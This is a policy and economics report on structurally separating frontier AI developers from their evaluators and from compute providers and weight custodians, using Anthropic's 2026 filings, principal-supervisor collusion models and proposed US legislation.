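# Separating AI developers, their evaluators and the holders of model weights and computing power

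## The three roles and how closely they are tied today

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Training one of these models takes a huge number of specialised chips and produces a file of numbers, the model weights, which anyone with enough chips can run. The three roles are training the model, testing whether it is dangerous, and looking after the weights and the computers they run on. In 2026 a single company often fills all three roles, or fills some of them and has invested in the companies that fill the rest.

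Lawyers, economists and AI safety researchers have proposed giving the three roles to separate parties. Some care mainly about competition, because a company that rents computers to its rivals can give its own models better terms. Others care about safety, because a developer that controls its own testing can hide a bad result. An outsider with independent knowledge of the model could contradict the developer. The safety argument works only if the outsiders don't secretly cooperate with the developer, so it matters who owns, pays and depends on whom.

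### How developers train, store, test and serve a model

A model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Engineers feed it text, code and images. Software measures how badly the network predicted each piece and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This goes on for weeks or months, on thousands of chips or more. Further training, using people's ratings and automatically graded problems, teaches the network to follow instructions. The developer controls nearly everything in this process, including the data, the size of the run and when to stop. It also saves copies along the way, so "the model" is a family of files, some of which outsiders never hear about.

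In this field, "compute" means both the chips and data centres and the amount of calculation they perform. A compute provider owns or operates data centres and rents their capacity to developers. It controls the building, the electricity, the network and the physical machines. It knows how many chips a customer has and can meter the power they draw, but it doesn't ordinarily know what the customer's programs are calculating. Several companies can share the provider's role. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), lenders have funded special-purpose companies that buy chips and rent them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The legal owners of those chips probably learn little about their use beyond whether the rent has been paid.

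A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. To run the model, its operator has to load the weights into the chips' memory, so a developer that rents machines has put a copy of its weights in another company's building. Encryption and contract terms limit what that company can do with the copy, but they don't make the company a custodian. A custodian is a party that holds weights, the keys to them or compute on terms that limit what the developer can do alone. It might, for example, unlock the weights for a new use only after a second party agrees. A cloud company that stores a customer's files and returns them on request imposes no such limit.

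The developer's own staff test the model during and after training. An evaluator is an outside body, such as the American nonprofit METR or the British government's AI Security Institute, that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. Evaluators commonly send questions and tasks to a model that stays on machines the developer controls. The developer therefore tends to decide which version they test, for how long and with how much access, regardless of who pays them.

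Serving means running copies of the finished model to answer customers. Developers do this through their own apps and through cloud marketplaces, where a business buys access to the model with its existing Amazon, Google or Microsoft account. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to the developer.

Some developers publish their weights instead, which divides the work among several parties. Dries Buytaert, who founded the Drupal software project, describes this division in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). One organisation trains the model and decides to release it, a repository such as Hugging Face distributes the files, another team may retrain them, and a product builder decides which data and tools the model can reach. Buytaert wants legal duties to fall on whoever controls each of these decisions. A custodian would have nothing to guard after release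 because, as Buytaert acknowledges, the developer can't withdraw the published copies.

### Separation, collusion and what resembles collusion

Structural separation forbids one owner from holding two given roles. American lawmakers have used it to keep railroads from owning coal mines and banks from engaging in commerce. Asad Ramzanali recounts this history in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2026), an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, and proposes the same rule for cloud companies to promote competition and economic security. Functional separation is weaker. It lets one owner hold both roles but requires barriers between the divisions that perform them. A cloud company under such a rule could keep its model-building team, but the team could not look at what rival developers do on the company's servers. Both divisions would still answer to the same chief executive and shareholders,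 so someone would have to keep checking the barrier.

In the debate over AI oversight, collusion is a secret understanding to misreport or stay silent between parties that are meant to check each other. For example, an evaluator and a developer collude if the evaluator finds that a model can break into a power company's network and the two agree to leave this out of the published report.

The same clean report can have more innocent causes. The evaluator's managers may want the next contract and may have got into the habit of reading ambiguous results kindly, though nobody asked them to. This is capture, in which a checker drifts towards the interests of the party it checks without any secret agreement. Or the evaluator and the developer may both have been honest but relied on the same test questions, which failed to bring out the ability.

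Collusion, capture and blind spots need different remedies. Collusion leaves something an insider can disclose, such as a message, a payment or the memory of a conversation. Captured evaluators may leave nothing, because none of them did anything they would describe as wrong. A blind spot can be fixed only by testing the model in a different way, not by investigating people's motives. An ordinary confidentiality clause isn't collusion unless the parties use it to hide what they have a duty to report, but it can keep a cloud company or an evaluator just as quiet.

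Competition lawyers mostly use the word "collusion" for price-fixing, where rivals secretly agree to keep prices up. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on prices for access to their models, their customers would lose money, but neither company has the job of checking the other. Even if a regulator stopped every such cartel, it would not learn whether evaluators report honestly.

### The ties in December 2026

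Anthropic's ties are the best documented because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose its investors, suppliers and contracts. By then OpenAI had filed only confidentially and had postponed its listing until 2027, so its thinner public record is not evidence that its ties are looser.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Both companies also rent chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell their own competing models. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

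The contract terms in the table come from Anthropic's October filing, as itemized by deal in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Google's figure is raised to match the later prospectus. The hosting row draws on a 2026 funding announcement by Anthropic, which its investor GIC, a Singaporean fund, also published. The entry for Microsoft's stake in OpenAI dates from autumn 2025 and comes from NDTV Profit's *Alphabet, Amazon Stakes In Anthropic Boost Profit By Billions*, which drew partly on Microsoft's quarterly results. The Nvidia row and most of the rows on common ownership rely on Ramzanali's essay, and this report cites no filing for them.

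| Kind of tie | Company | What the tie consists of | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner for compute and models | Google | Cloud business, its own AI chips (TPUs), Gemini models | Ramzanali |
| | Microsoft | Azure cloud, some of its own chips, its own models | Ramzanali |
| | Amazon | AWS cloud, its own chips, Nova models | Ramzanali |
| | SpaceX | Colossus data centres and an AI unit, formerly Elon Musk's company xAI | Anthropic's announcement, via GIC, for the data centres |
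| Shares in Anthropic | Amazon | 14.6%, non-voting, worth about $161 billion at the offer price | Prospectus, via Lichtenberg |
| | Google | 13.4%, non-voting, worth about $147 billion at the offer price | Prospectus, via Lichtenberg |
| | Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, TSMC | Bought into a $26 billion private placement, of which Google took about $10 billion | Lichtenberg |
| Shares in OpenAI | Microsoft | 27% in autumn 2025, after backing of $13.75 billion | NDTV Profit |
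| | Nvidia | Becoming one of the largest investors, as of early 2026 | Ramzanali |
| Hosting and resale | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | All three offer Anthropic's Claude models; cloud marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in January to September 2026 | Announcement, via GIC; prospectus, via Lichtenberg |
| Anthropic's spending contracts | Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in rent for Google-designed chips, on five-year leases | October filing, via Tom's Hardware |
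| | Google | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Prospectus, via Lichtenberg |
| | SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | October filing, via Tom's Hardware |
| | Amazon | At least $110 billion, May 2026 to April 2036 | Prospectus, via Lichtenberg |
| | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to May 2033 | October filing, via Tom's Hardware |
| | Nscale and Lambda, smaller cloud companies | Up to $44.6 billion and about $41.3 billion, into 2033 and 2034 | October filing, via Tom's Hardware |

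The shareholdings are large but give little formal control. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mainly hold non-voting stock. The seven co-founders together have 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Amazon also holds notes convertible into stock. Converting them all would raise its share to 23.6%, but a 12% cap currently prevents this. None of this lets Amazon or Google dictate what Anthropic publishes about its models. Any influence they have comes from the chips and the sales channel they provide, and they stand to gain or lose from changes in the share price.

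The spending contracts may bind the parties more tightly than the shares do. Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November 2026 put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure". This equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under deals without fixed amounts, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). About $70 billion falls due within twelve months, and Anthropic has roughly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). Suppliers that rely on these commitments to build data centres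 need Anthropic to keep growing, even if they own no shares in it.

Some of the contracts are firmer than others. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon minimum sums whether or not it uses the machines, and can end those contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Either Anthropic or SpaceX can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027.

These ties can be defended on competition grounds. *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (Meyers and Bourreau, 2025) concluded that the big cloud companies had on balance helped competition among AI developers by lowering the cost of entry and supporting smaller firms. It found limited evidence that the cloud companies had unduly constrained those firms' choices. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, though the authors say the views are their own, and the paper predates most of the contracts in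 the table. But an investment that helps a new developer enter the market can still give the investor a reason to keep quiet about that developer later.

### A developer with something to hide

A hypothetical developer rents its chips from two cloud companies, one of which owns a seventh of the developer. It has promised to declare every large training run and to let an outside evaluator test each model before release.

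Suppose it secretly trains a model much larger than any it has declared. It would need silence from:

- the engineers who start and monitor the run, and the staff who divide the chips between teams;
- the executives who approved the run, and probably the finance staff who book its cost;
- colleagues who later use the model, or who work out from their missing chips that something big is going on;
- the cloud company's data centre operators, if they notice anything unusual.

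The evaluator isn't on this list, because it can't test a model it has never heard of. Nor are the companies that lease out the chips or lend money to buy them, since they know that the chips exist and not what the chips are doing. The operators may not know much either. Anthropic, to take a real case for scale, runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it splits the total. Tom's Hardware estimated that at least $5.9 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. A secret run costing $200 million would come to about 3% of that. (Nothing in the filings suggests that Anthropic has hidden a run.)

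Now suppose that the developer trains the model openly, its own tests turn up a dangerous ability, and it wants to release the model anyway. The list changes to:

- the staff who ran the tests, and everyone who read the results;
- the managers who decided to go ahead;
- the evaluator, if it found the same thing;
- any government body or second evaluator that tested the same copy.

The cloud company drops out because it cannot know how the model scored. The developer may not need the evaluator's silence either. If the developer hands over an earlier, weaker copy or allows too little time for testing, the evaluator can honestly report that it found nothing.

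The cloud company is the one outsider whose silence might matter for the hidden run, and its incentives conflict. As a shareholder, it would lose money from a scandal. A 10% fall from the offer price would cost Amazon about $16 billion on paper, more than the $11 billion a year that Anthropic's minimum commitment comes to if spread evenly. A fixed contract gives the cloud company some protection, since the developer can't retaliate by taking its business elsewhere. SpaceX has less protection, because a customer free to leave on 90 days' notice could take away about $3.1 billion a month. A cloud company that sells its own models might also be glad to see the developer embarrassed, but its other customers would not want it to discuss anyone's workloads in public. It is hard to predict which of these incentives would prevail.

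Some developers supply their own computing power. Google trains Gemini in its own data centres on chips it designed, so everyone who would have to know about a hidden training run works for Google.

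## Why separating checkers can make collusion harder

Ordinary offices face a small version of this problem, because a clerk who both opens customers' cheques and records who has paid can pocket a cheque and mark the debt as settled. Firms therefore give the two jobs to different people, a practice accountants call segregation of duties. A thief then needs a partner, or has to hope nobody compares the bank deposits with the ledger.

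Two clerks can still agree to steal together, and preventing that costs money. The dissertation *Internal controls, collusion, and hierarchical structure* models this trade-off. In its model, controls of this kind raise a firm's expected output as long as employees must give something up to collude. But where employees can collude fairly easily, the controls leave the employer and the employees, taken together, worse off. It therefore matters how much it takes to prevent collusion, and economists have a standard model for working that out.

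### The principal, the supervisor and the agent

In a model that the French economist Jean Tirole published in 1986, a principal wants a job done but can't see how well it is going. An agent does the job and knows things that the principal doesn't. A supervisor investigates the agent for the principal and sometimes finds proof of what the agent would like to hide. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, credit Tirole with the first study of bribes in a hierarchy of this kind. Shareholders, a manager and an auditor form such a hierarchy, and so do a government, an AI developer and an evaluator.

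The basic version assumes that the supervisor can hide proof but can't forge it. If disclosure would cost the agent $100m, the agent will pay a bribe of up to $100m to prevent it. The principal can respond by paying the supervisor at least as much for disclosure as the bribe would be worth to them.

The principal can also shrink the amount at stake. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) analyzes a monopoly whose costs are either high or low. A low-cost firm that passes for a high-cost one keeps the difference as extra profit, and this profit grows with the quantity the government orders from firms reporting high costs. The government therefore does best to order less from those firms. Consumers get less of the service, but the government can pay the regulator less to stay honest. The counterpart for AI would be a milder consequence for a bad test result, such as a month's delay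 instead of a ban on release. Developers would have less reason to hide the result, but a delay would be a weak response to a dangerous model.

All of this assumes a principal who can pay and punish the supervisor. When a developer hires its own evaluator, there may be no such principal, and the evaluator's only rewards for honesty may be a clear conscience and a good reputation.

### What a checker's silence costs

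Suppose that hiding a violation is worth G = $100m to a developer. A secret dollar is worth only k = 0.5 to whoever receives it, because the recipient has to disguise it and can't spend it freely. A checker who stays silent gives up an honest reward, w, and runs a risk of p = 0.1 of a penalty of F = $200m. The developer can offer at most $100m, which the checker values at $50m. Silence costs the checker w plus an expected penalty of $20m. The deal fails if

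w + pF > kG

and so w must exceed $30m.

If two separate checkers both hold the proof, the developer has to bribe both. It can split its $100m evenly and offer each $50m, which is worth $25m to the checker. Each checker still faces an expected penalty of $20m, so an honest reward of just over $5m each is enough to prevent the deal. An uneven split doesn't help the developer, because whatever it adds to one offer it must take from the other.

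Adding a second checker cuts the total the principal must pay in rewards from $30m to $10m. The $20m saving equals the second checker's expected penalty. Splitting the bribe between two checkers saves nothing by itself, because without penalties one checker would need $50m and two would need $25m each. Laffont gets the same result in a footnote, where two regulators who coordinate their demands each need half the reward and together cost as much as one.

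The saving therefore depends on the penalty. An evaluator with only $30m can't pay a $200m fine, so its expected loss is $3m instead of $20m. The table shows the reward for honesty needed to stop the deal under this and other changes to the example.

| Change to the example | One checker needs more than | Each of two checkers needs more than | Saving in total rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30m | $5m | $20m |
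| A checker can lose at most $30m | $47m | $22m | $3m |
| Nobody penalises checkers | $50m | $25m | None |
| The developer also pays a $100m fine if the violation comes out | $75m | $27.5m | $20m |
| Favours replace cash (k = 0.8, p = 0.02) | $76m | $36m | $4m |

If the developer owns the checker, the inequality changes more drastically. Money moves between them without loss, so k is 1, and the reward no longer counts because the developer would be paying itself. That leaves only the expected penalty of $20m to deter a gain of $100m. To match the gain, the penalty would have to be $1 billion or the chance of discovery 50%. Similarly, Khalil and Lawarrée (2006) find in a more general model that if an agent can compromise an auditor's independence fairly easily, the auditor can be totally useless, even with very stiff sanctions for fraud.

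A cloud company that owns a seventh of the developer is an intermediate case. Its stake is worth about $14m more if the violation stays hidden, and nobody has to pay a bribe that an insider could later disclose. Even with no reward for reporting, the $20m expected penalty would be enough to make the company report the violation. At a 5% chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be only $10m, and the company would gain by keeping quiet without being asked.

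### Internal and external auditors

Punishing the developer more harshly to prevent collusion can backfire, as Kofman and Lawarrée (1993) show in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*. In their model, shareholders rely on an auditor's report when they set a manager's contract, and the auditor and the manager can collude. A heavier punishment for the manager raises the bribe he is willing to offer, which makes it more expensive to keep the auditor honest. The shareholders therefore do best with less than the harshest available punishment, even if they can impose unlimited punishments and audits are free.

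If the checker stays silent, the developer avoids the $100m fine in the table unless the secret comes out anyway, which has a 10% chance. This raises G to $190m, so a single checker's reward has to rise from $30m to $75m. The fine may still be worth having because it discourages the violation.

The same paper distinguishes internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, from external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best contract may combine them, using internal audits routinely and external audits at random. At an AI developer, the company's safety staff would do the regular testing, and an outsider would sometimes repeat it.

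The model assumes, rather than shows, that the external auditor is always honest. An AI evaluator that depends on developers for access and future work may not meet that assumption. Other industries have a good deal of evidence on what happens to inspectors in that position. The theory can still guide what to do if every available checker can be corrupted.

### Two corruptible checkers

Laffont and Martimort's *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) assumes that all the regulators are self-interested. It finds that splitting tasks and monitoring methods among several regulators can limit each one's freedom to make secret deals with the firm, and so make such deals (which economists often call "capture") cheaper to prevent. The result depends on how the regulators' secret offers work, and holds when the firm would accept them whatever its private circumstances.

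Laffont's own explanation is that a regulator with proof against a firm can't tell whether his colleague has it too. If the colleague has it and reports it, the firm gains nothing from a bribe, so it won't pay one. A bribe therefore helps the firm only when the colleague has found nothing, and the government can keep its reward for a regulator who reports alone.

The saving from separation depends on how often both checkers find proof. Suppose that a developer has committed a violation and that two checkers each have an independent 80% chance of finding proof. If we leave penalties aside, as Laffont does, it takes a $50m reward to outbid the developer's bribe. A single body that ran both sets of tests would find proof 96% of the time, so its expected reward would be $48m. Two separate checkers would be rewarded only when exactly one of them found proof, which would happen 32% of the time,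 so their expected rewards would total $16m. If each checker's chance were only 20%, the expected total would be $18m for the single body and still $16m for the separate checkers, so separation would save $2m instead of $32m.

This matters for AI because most proposals to separate the three roles would give the outsiders different things to look at. In the hidden training run described earlier, the cloud company might be the only one with proof, so the relevant reward is $30m for one checker, not $5m each for two. Separating the cloud company from the developer removes the problem of common ownership, but it doesn't provide a second witness unless another party can see the same violation.

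When they can, the principal can set them against each other. In their prisoner's dilemma paper, Kofman and Lawarrée send two corruptible supervisors to the same agent at the same time. If both report the truth, neither gets a bonus. If one lies and the other doesn't, the liar pays a penalty and the truth-teller collects a reward. The agent can't offer each of them more than half of what it is hiding. Each supervisor then does better by telling the truth, as long as both the penalty and the reward exceed that bribe. In the running example, each bribe is at most $25m, so a reward and a penalty slightly above that would be enough. If both tell the truth, the principal never pays the reward.

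Sending two supervisors every time is expensive, so Kofman and Lawarrée also ask whether the principal could send the second only sometimes and compensate with a heavier penalty. This fails even with an unlimited penalty, as long as the reward can't exceed what the agent is hiding and the principal either always or never tells the supervisors who went first. If each supervisor expects the other to take the bribe, neither expects to pay the penalty.

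Their solution is to tell the second supervisor only some of the time that he is second. A supervisor who knows he is second also knows that the first one has lied. He can collect the reward for certain, so he will want a bribe that the agent can't afford. If the agent is hiding $100m, and the principal sends a second supervisor half the time and informs him on half of those occasions, their formulas require a reward of a little over $80m and a penalty of $220m. This assumes that bribes reach the supervisor at full value. A government could copy the scheme by ordering surprise second tests of AI models that had passed, and telling some of the second evaluators that another evaluator had already cleared the model.

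### Where the separation gives way

The main weakness in this literature, including Laffont's own work, is what he calls the "naive assumption" that separated regulators don't collude with one another. If they collude perfectly, the government is back to having one regulator. He suggests keeping them unsure of what the others know, because people who can't verify each other's information find it harder to agree on a deal. That has a drawback in AI safety, where evaluators who share methods and early findings probably catch more problems.

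Laffont and Meleu (2001), in *Separation of powers and development*, compare poor countries with rich ones. They show that separating regulators is worth more where secret deals are easy, because keeping regulators honest is otherwise so expensive. But separation is also harder to achieve there, because regulators who can easily make deals with a firm can usually make them with each other too.

Repeated dealings make both sorts of deal easier. Courts won't enforce a bribe, so in a single encounter each side has reason to cheat. If the parties expect to meet again, each can punish cheating by ending the arrangement. Suppose each of the two checkers in the example would get $6m for reporting. Silence is worth at most $5m after the expected penalty, so they report. But if a checker expects to be bribed on five successive models, silence is worth up to $25m, and the $6m is no longer attractive.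 Kofman and Lawarrée acknowledge that repetition makes collusion more likely and that their scheme requires the supervisors not to communicate. They think this requirement is reasonable for a principal who can draw on a very large pool of supervisors. But the pool of people who can test a frontier model is probably small, and many of them know each other.

A developer might offer favours instead of cash, such as early access to a new model, a joint publication or an invitation to advise. The recipient can enjoy these openly, which raises k, and none of them looks like a crime, which lowers p. With k = 0.8 and p = 0.02, as in the last row of the table, the benefit of a second checker shrinks from $20m to $4m. However, no developer could plausibly give favours worth $100m, so the amounts on offer would also be much smaller.

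Job offers are the most worrying favour because they go to individuals. In the model, the checker is a single decision-maker, but a $30m reward for honesty would go to the evaluating organisation and may not change the lead tester's salary. If the lead tester can tone down a finding alone, a job offer worth $2m to them might be enough to persuade them.

*A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (De Chiara and Schwarz, 2023) models a firm and a policymaker who deal with each other repeatedly, with an agency gathering the information. Banning regulators from later jobs in the industry altogether would throw away the benefits of regulatory experience. A conditional restriction can still deter capture, and skilled regulators don't necessarily lose appealing careers. For AI evaluators, the condition would need careful drafting, since an outright ban might put off the people who know how to test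 AI models.

A developer can also pay a checker not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from the usual kind of collusion, in which a supervisor agrees to misreport what it has already found. They conclude that the principal can ignore deals not to look if supervision is likely to turn up information at low cost. Testing a frontier model for dangerous abilities is expensive and may fail, so the principal probably can't ignore such deals in AI evaluation. If an evaluator quietly agrees to run a shallow test, there is no hidden result for a whistleblower to reveal.

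Finally, two checkers who review each other's work can each go easy on the other in return for the same treatment, without any payment. Laffont warns that mutual supervision invites this trade. Checkers may also simply do less work. Kofman and Lawarrée assume that supervision takes no effort, but testing a model takes a lot. A bonus paid only to a checker who reports the truth when the other doesn't gives each little reason to work hard if the other will probably find the problem anyway. And if both rely on records that the developer supplied, a single falsified record misleads them both.

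### When one better-paid checker does better

In the example, a second checker saves $20m in rewards. If its staff, computers and access to the model cost more than that, the principal does better to keep one checker and pay it over $30m for an honest adverse report. If penalties are hard to collect, the second checker saves only a few million, so a much lower cost is enough to make one checker the better choice. Kofman and Lawarrée suspect that duplicated cost is why governments don't use their two-supervisor scheme more often. One checker is also better if the two would talk to each other anyway, or if neither could see enough to make sense of the evidence alone.

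Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006) point out that a reward big enough to stop a checker from taking bribes also gives it a reason to extort. An evaluator that earns $30m for reporting a violation can threaten to report one unless the developer pays. They argue that a principal should sometimes put up with bribery but never with extortion. A bribe at least costs the guilty something, while extortion punishes good behaviour. The remedy is what they call hard information, evidence that the checker can't invent. A log showing that a model broke into a test server comes close to this. A judgement that a model "seems deceptive" does not, and a highly paid checker could use such a judgement to extort a developer if no one else could contradict it.

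Rewards for refusing bribes also go to auditors who would have refused anyway. In Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, the principal can't tell honest auditors from dishonest ones, so it has to reward both. Tolerating some collusion may be cheaper, although the dishonest auditors then weaken the deterrent. That may be sensible when the principal only stands to lose money, but it is much harder to defend if the buried finding is that a model can help someone build a weapon.

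The calculations so far also leave out honest mistakes, which can justify a second checker even when the bribery calculations do not. Suppose each checker wrongly clears 10% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If a release needs both approvals, 1% of dangerous models get through, but 19% of safe ones are blocked. Laffont, drawing on work by Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, finds that requiring both approvals is the better rule when mistakes cause large losses and bad projects are common. How far this applies to AI depends on how often developers submit dangerous models and whether two evaluators who use similar tests make independent errors.

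## Splitting AI development from ownership of computing power

A cloud company that owns part of a developer has a reason to keep quiet about what the developer does, and if a developer owns its data centres, there may be no outsider who can see its work. Several American lawyers and politicians want to forbid one or both of these arrangements. Most are worried about monopoly rather than safety, and they disagree about who should have to sell what.

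### Who would have to sell what

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, proposes rules to increase competition in AI. Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* includes options that would keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models (general-purpose models on which other products run), make Big Tech firms sell their cloud businesses, or stop chip designers from investing in developers. Amazon could satisfy the first by giving up its Nova models, but the second would require it to sell Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. AI Now doesn't set deadlines or ownership thresholds for these rules or specify which contracts would survive them.

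In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) make a more detailed case for separating cloud computing from AI models and applications. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud, models and applications. Under their proposal, cloud companies would sell computing capacity much as electricity companies sell power. They couldn't own a model that competes with their customers' models, so they would have no reason to give it the best machines or the lowest price. The professors cite as a precedent the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped American railroads from carrying goods produced by companies in which they had a stake. The proposal would let cloud companies keep designing chips if regulators found the combination useful.

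Narechania and Sitaraman argue for separation largely because it is easier to enforce than equal treatment. A regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business, instead of comparing prices and service across customers or waiting for complaints from businesses that may be afraid of their supplier. But an independent cloud company could still overcharge some customers or turn them away, so Narechania and Sitaraman would add equal-access rules, and perhaps a government-run cloud as an alternative.

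A draft bill in Ramzanali's *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) would give companies that rent out basic computing capacity 12 months to divest any business that sells AI models, AI applications or finished software. They could still use AI to run their own operations. The separated companies could not share directors, employees or contractors. Developers could keep renting computing capacity, but cloud companies could not offer volume discounts or free credits, charge customers for moving their data out, or favour affiliates when chips are scarce. Ramzanali wants to end self-dealing and lock-in, and to reduce the security risk of an economy that depends on three cloud companies.

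The draft exempts "private clouds", meaning computers that a company uses only for itself. Meta could therefore keep training models in its own data centres. Ramzanali accepts this because companies of all sizes run their own computers and, in his view, doing so doesn't distort the market.

Ramzanali (2026) makes a broader proposal in *After the AI Crash*, which sets out what Congress should do if the AI boom ends in a financial crisis. He worries that chip and cloud companies invest in AI developers, who spend the money on chips and cloud services. He proposes "a Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that made American banks choose between taking deposits and underwriting securities. That law split J.P. Morgan & Co. into a commercial bank and the investment bank Morgan Stanley. Congress repealed the law's central provisions in 1999, after they had been weakened over decades.

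Under the AI version, companies that develop models, or software that uses AI, could not own data centres, chip factories or power plants, nor the cloud and chip-design businesses that go with them. They could still buy computing capacity. Ramzanali gives these examples of what would follow:

| Company | Would sell or leave | Would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Its dozens of investments in AI model and application companies | Its chip business |
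| OpenAI | Data centre joint ventures such as Stargate; shares in the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave | Its coding product, Codex, and its startup fund |
| Alphabet (Google) | Google Cloud and its chip, energy, connectivity and data centre divisions | Its software businesses |
| Amazon | AWS, with its chips, energy and data centres; AWS could not hold shares in Anthropic or OpenAI | Amazon.com, which could keep the Nova Act model |
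| Microsoft | Azure, with its data centres, chips and energy | Its software businesses |
| SpaceX | The AI company xAI, or else its plans for data centres in space | Whichever it chose |

Meta isn't among the examples, though the rule would cover its data centres. Ramzanali expects independent cloud companies to have much less reason to subsidise developers, who would then have to justify their spending to other investors.

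On 1 October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat whose Seattle district includes Amazon's headquarters, released the framework for her National AI Charter Act, which combines separation with safety regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. The framework would also ban cross-shareholdings, interlocking boards and exclusive bundling deals. AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. Saxena's *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (2026) reports that Jayapal confirmed on 1 December that AWS would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems.

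Rep. Pramila Jayapal's aims go well beyond competition. *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), published by her office, describes a framework that combines the separation found in bank charters with the pre-release testing required for nuclear materials. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown. She has not yet turned the framework into a bill.

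Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, is mainly meant to give the public half the shares in large AI companies. It would also separate large AI businesses from all other businesses, and its definitions are more exact than Jayapal's. But it counts data centres and AI chips as part of AI, so it would do little to make compute providers independent of developers. A developer could own all its computers, while Google would have to split its models and data centres from search and advertising.

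A last variant would put AI development under public control. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the government should take over the two developers if they fail as businesses. Publicly run laboratories would do the research and product work, and computing would become a utility with local or regional owners and regulated prices. The laboratories would no longer have shareholders to protect, but the government would be both running and inspecting them.

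### What a statute would have to define

Jayapal's framework does not define "AI company", the most basic term. Ramzanali's 2026 proposal covers anyone who develops "software that uses or embeds AI". Read literally, that would force a supermarket to break up if it developed its own AI stock-control software and ran its own server room. Sanders's bill sets numerical thresholds instead. It applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI, and counts a model only if its training took at least 10^25 calculations, a figure that officials would adjust each year. Numerical thresholds are easier to enforce, but the receipts test would miss a well-funded laboratory that had built a very powerful model and sold nothing.

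Control is harder to define, as railroad regulation showed. In *United States v. Delaware & Hudson* (1909), the Supreme Court ruled that owning shares in a coal company did not give a railroad an "interest" in that company's coal under the Hepburn Act, so railroads could keep their shares and still carry the coal.

Ramzanali's 2025 draft tries to prevent this with two tests. One company controls another if it has a right to at least 25% of the other's stock, profits, directors or assets on dissolution, or if it meets the looser test the US government uses to review foreign takeovers. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are both below 25%, and Amazon's would be even if it converted all its notes. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, which was 27% in autumn 2025, would count as control.

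The second test is "beneficial interest", which means access to a company's competitively sensitive information or the ability to affect its strategic decisions. This could cover Amazon and Google, but it could also be far too broad. AWS knows how many chips Anthropic has booked, which is competitively sensitive information. Read literally, the bill would treat the rental contract itself as giving AWS a beneficial interest in Anthropic, and would forbid the kind of dealing that Ramzanali wants to keep legal. A court might well avoid that reading, but it would be safer for the bill to exclude ordinary supply contracts explicitly.

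Banning all shareholdings, however small, would avoid arguments about percentages, but it could also block ordinary investments. Sanders's bill would bar any entity engaged in any other business from holding an AI company. If "hold" includes a small stake, the bill might stop an insurance company from buying Anthropic shares on the stock exchange.

Rules on shared directors also need careful drafting, because a board observer can hear what the directors hear without being one. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from November 2023 to July 2024 (Barnett 2026, *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*). Sanders's bill mentions only officers and directors, while Ramzanali's draft extends to employees, agents and representatives and would probably cover an observer.

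The same relationship shows why "exclusive" needs a definition. OpenAI at first had to use Microsoft as its only cloud provider. In January 2025 the companies replaced this with a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before going elsewhere, and in October 2025 they dropped that too. A ban on exclusive deals would have covered the first arrangement, but possibly not the second. It might also not cover a minimum purchase requirement so large that the customer has no money left for other suppliers.

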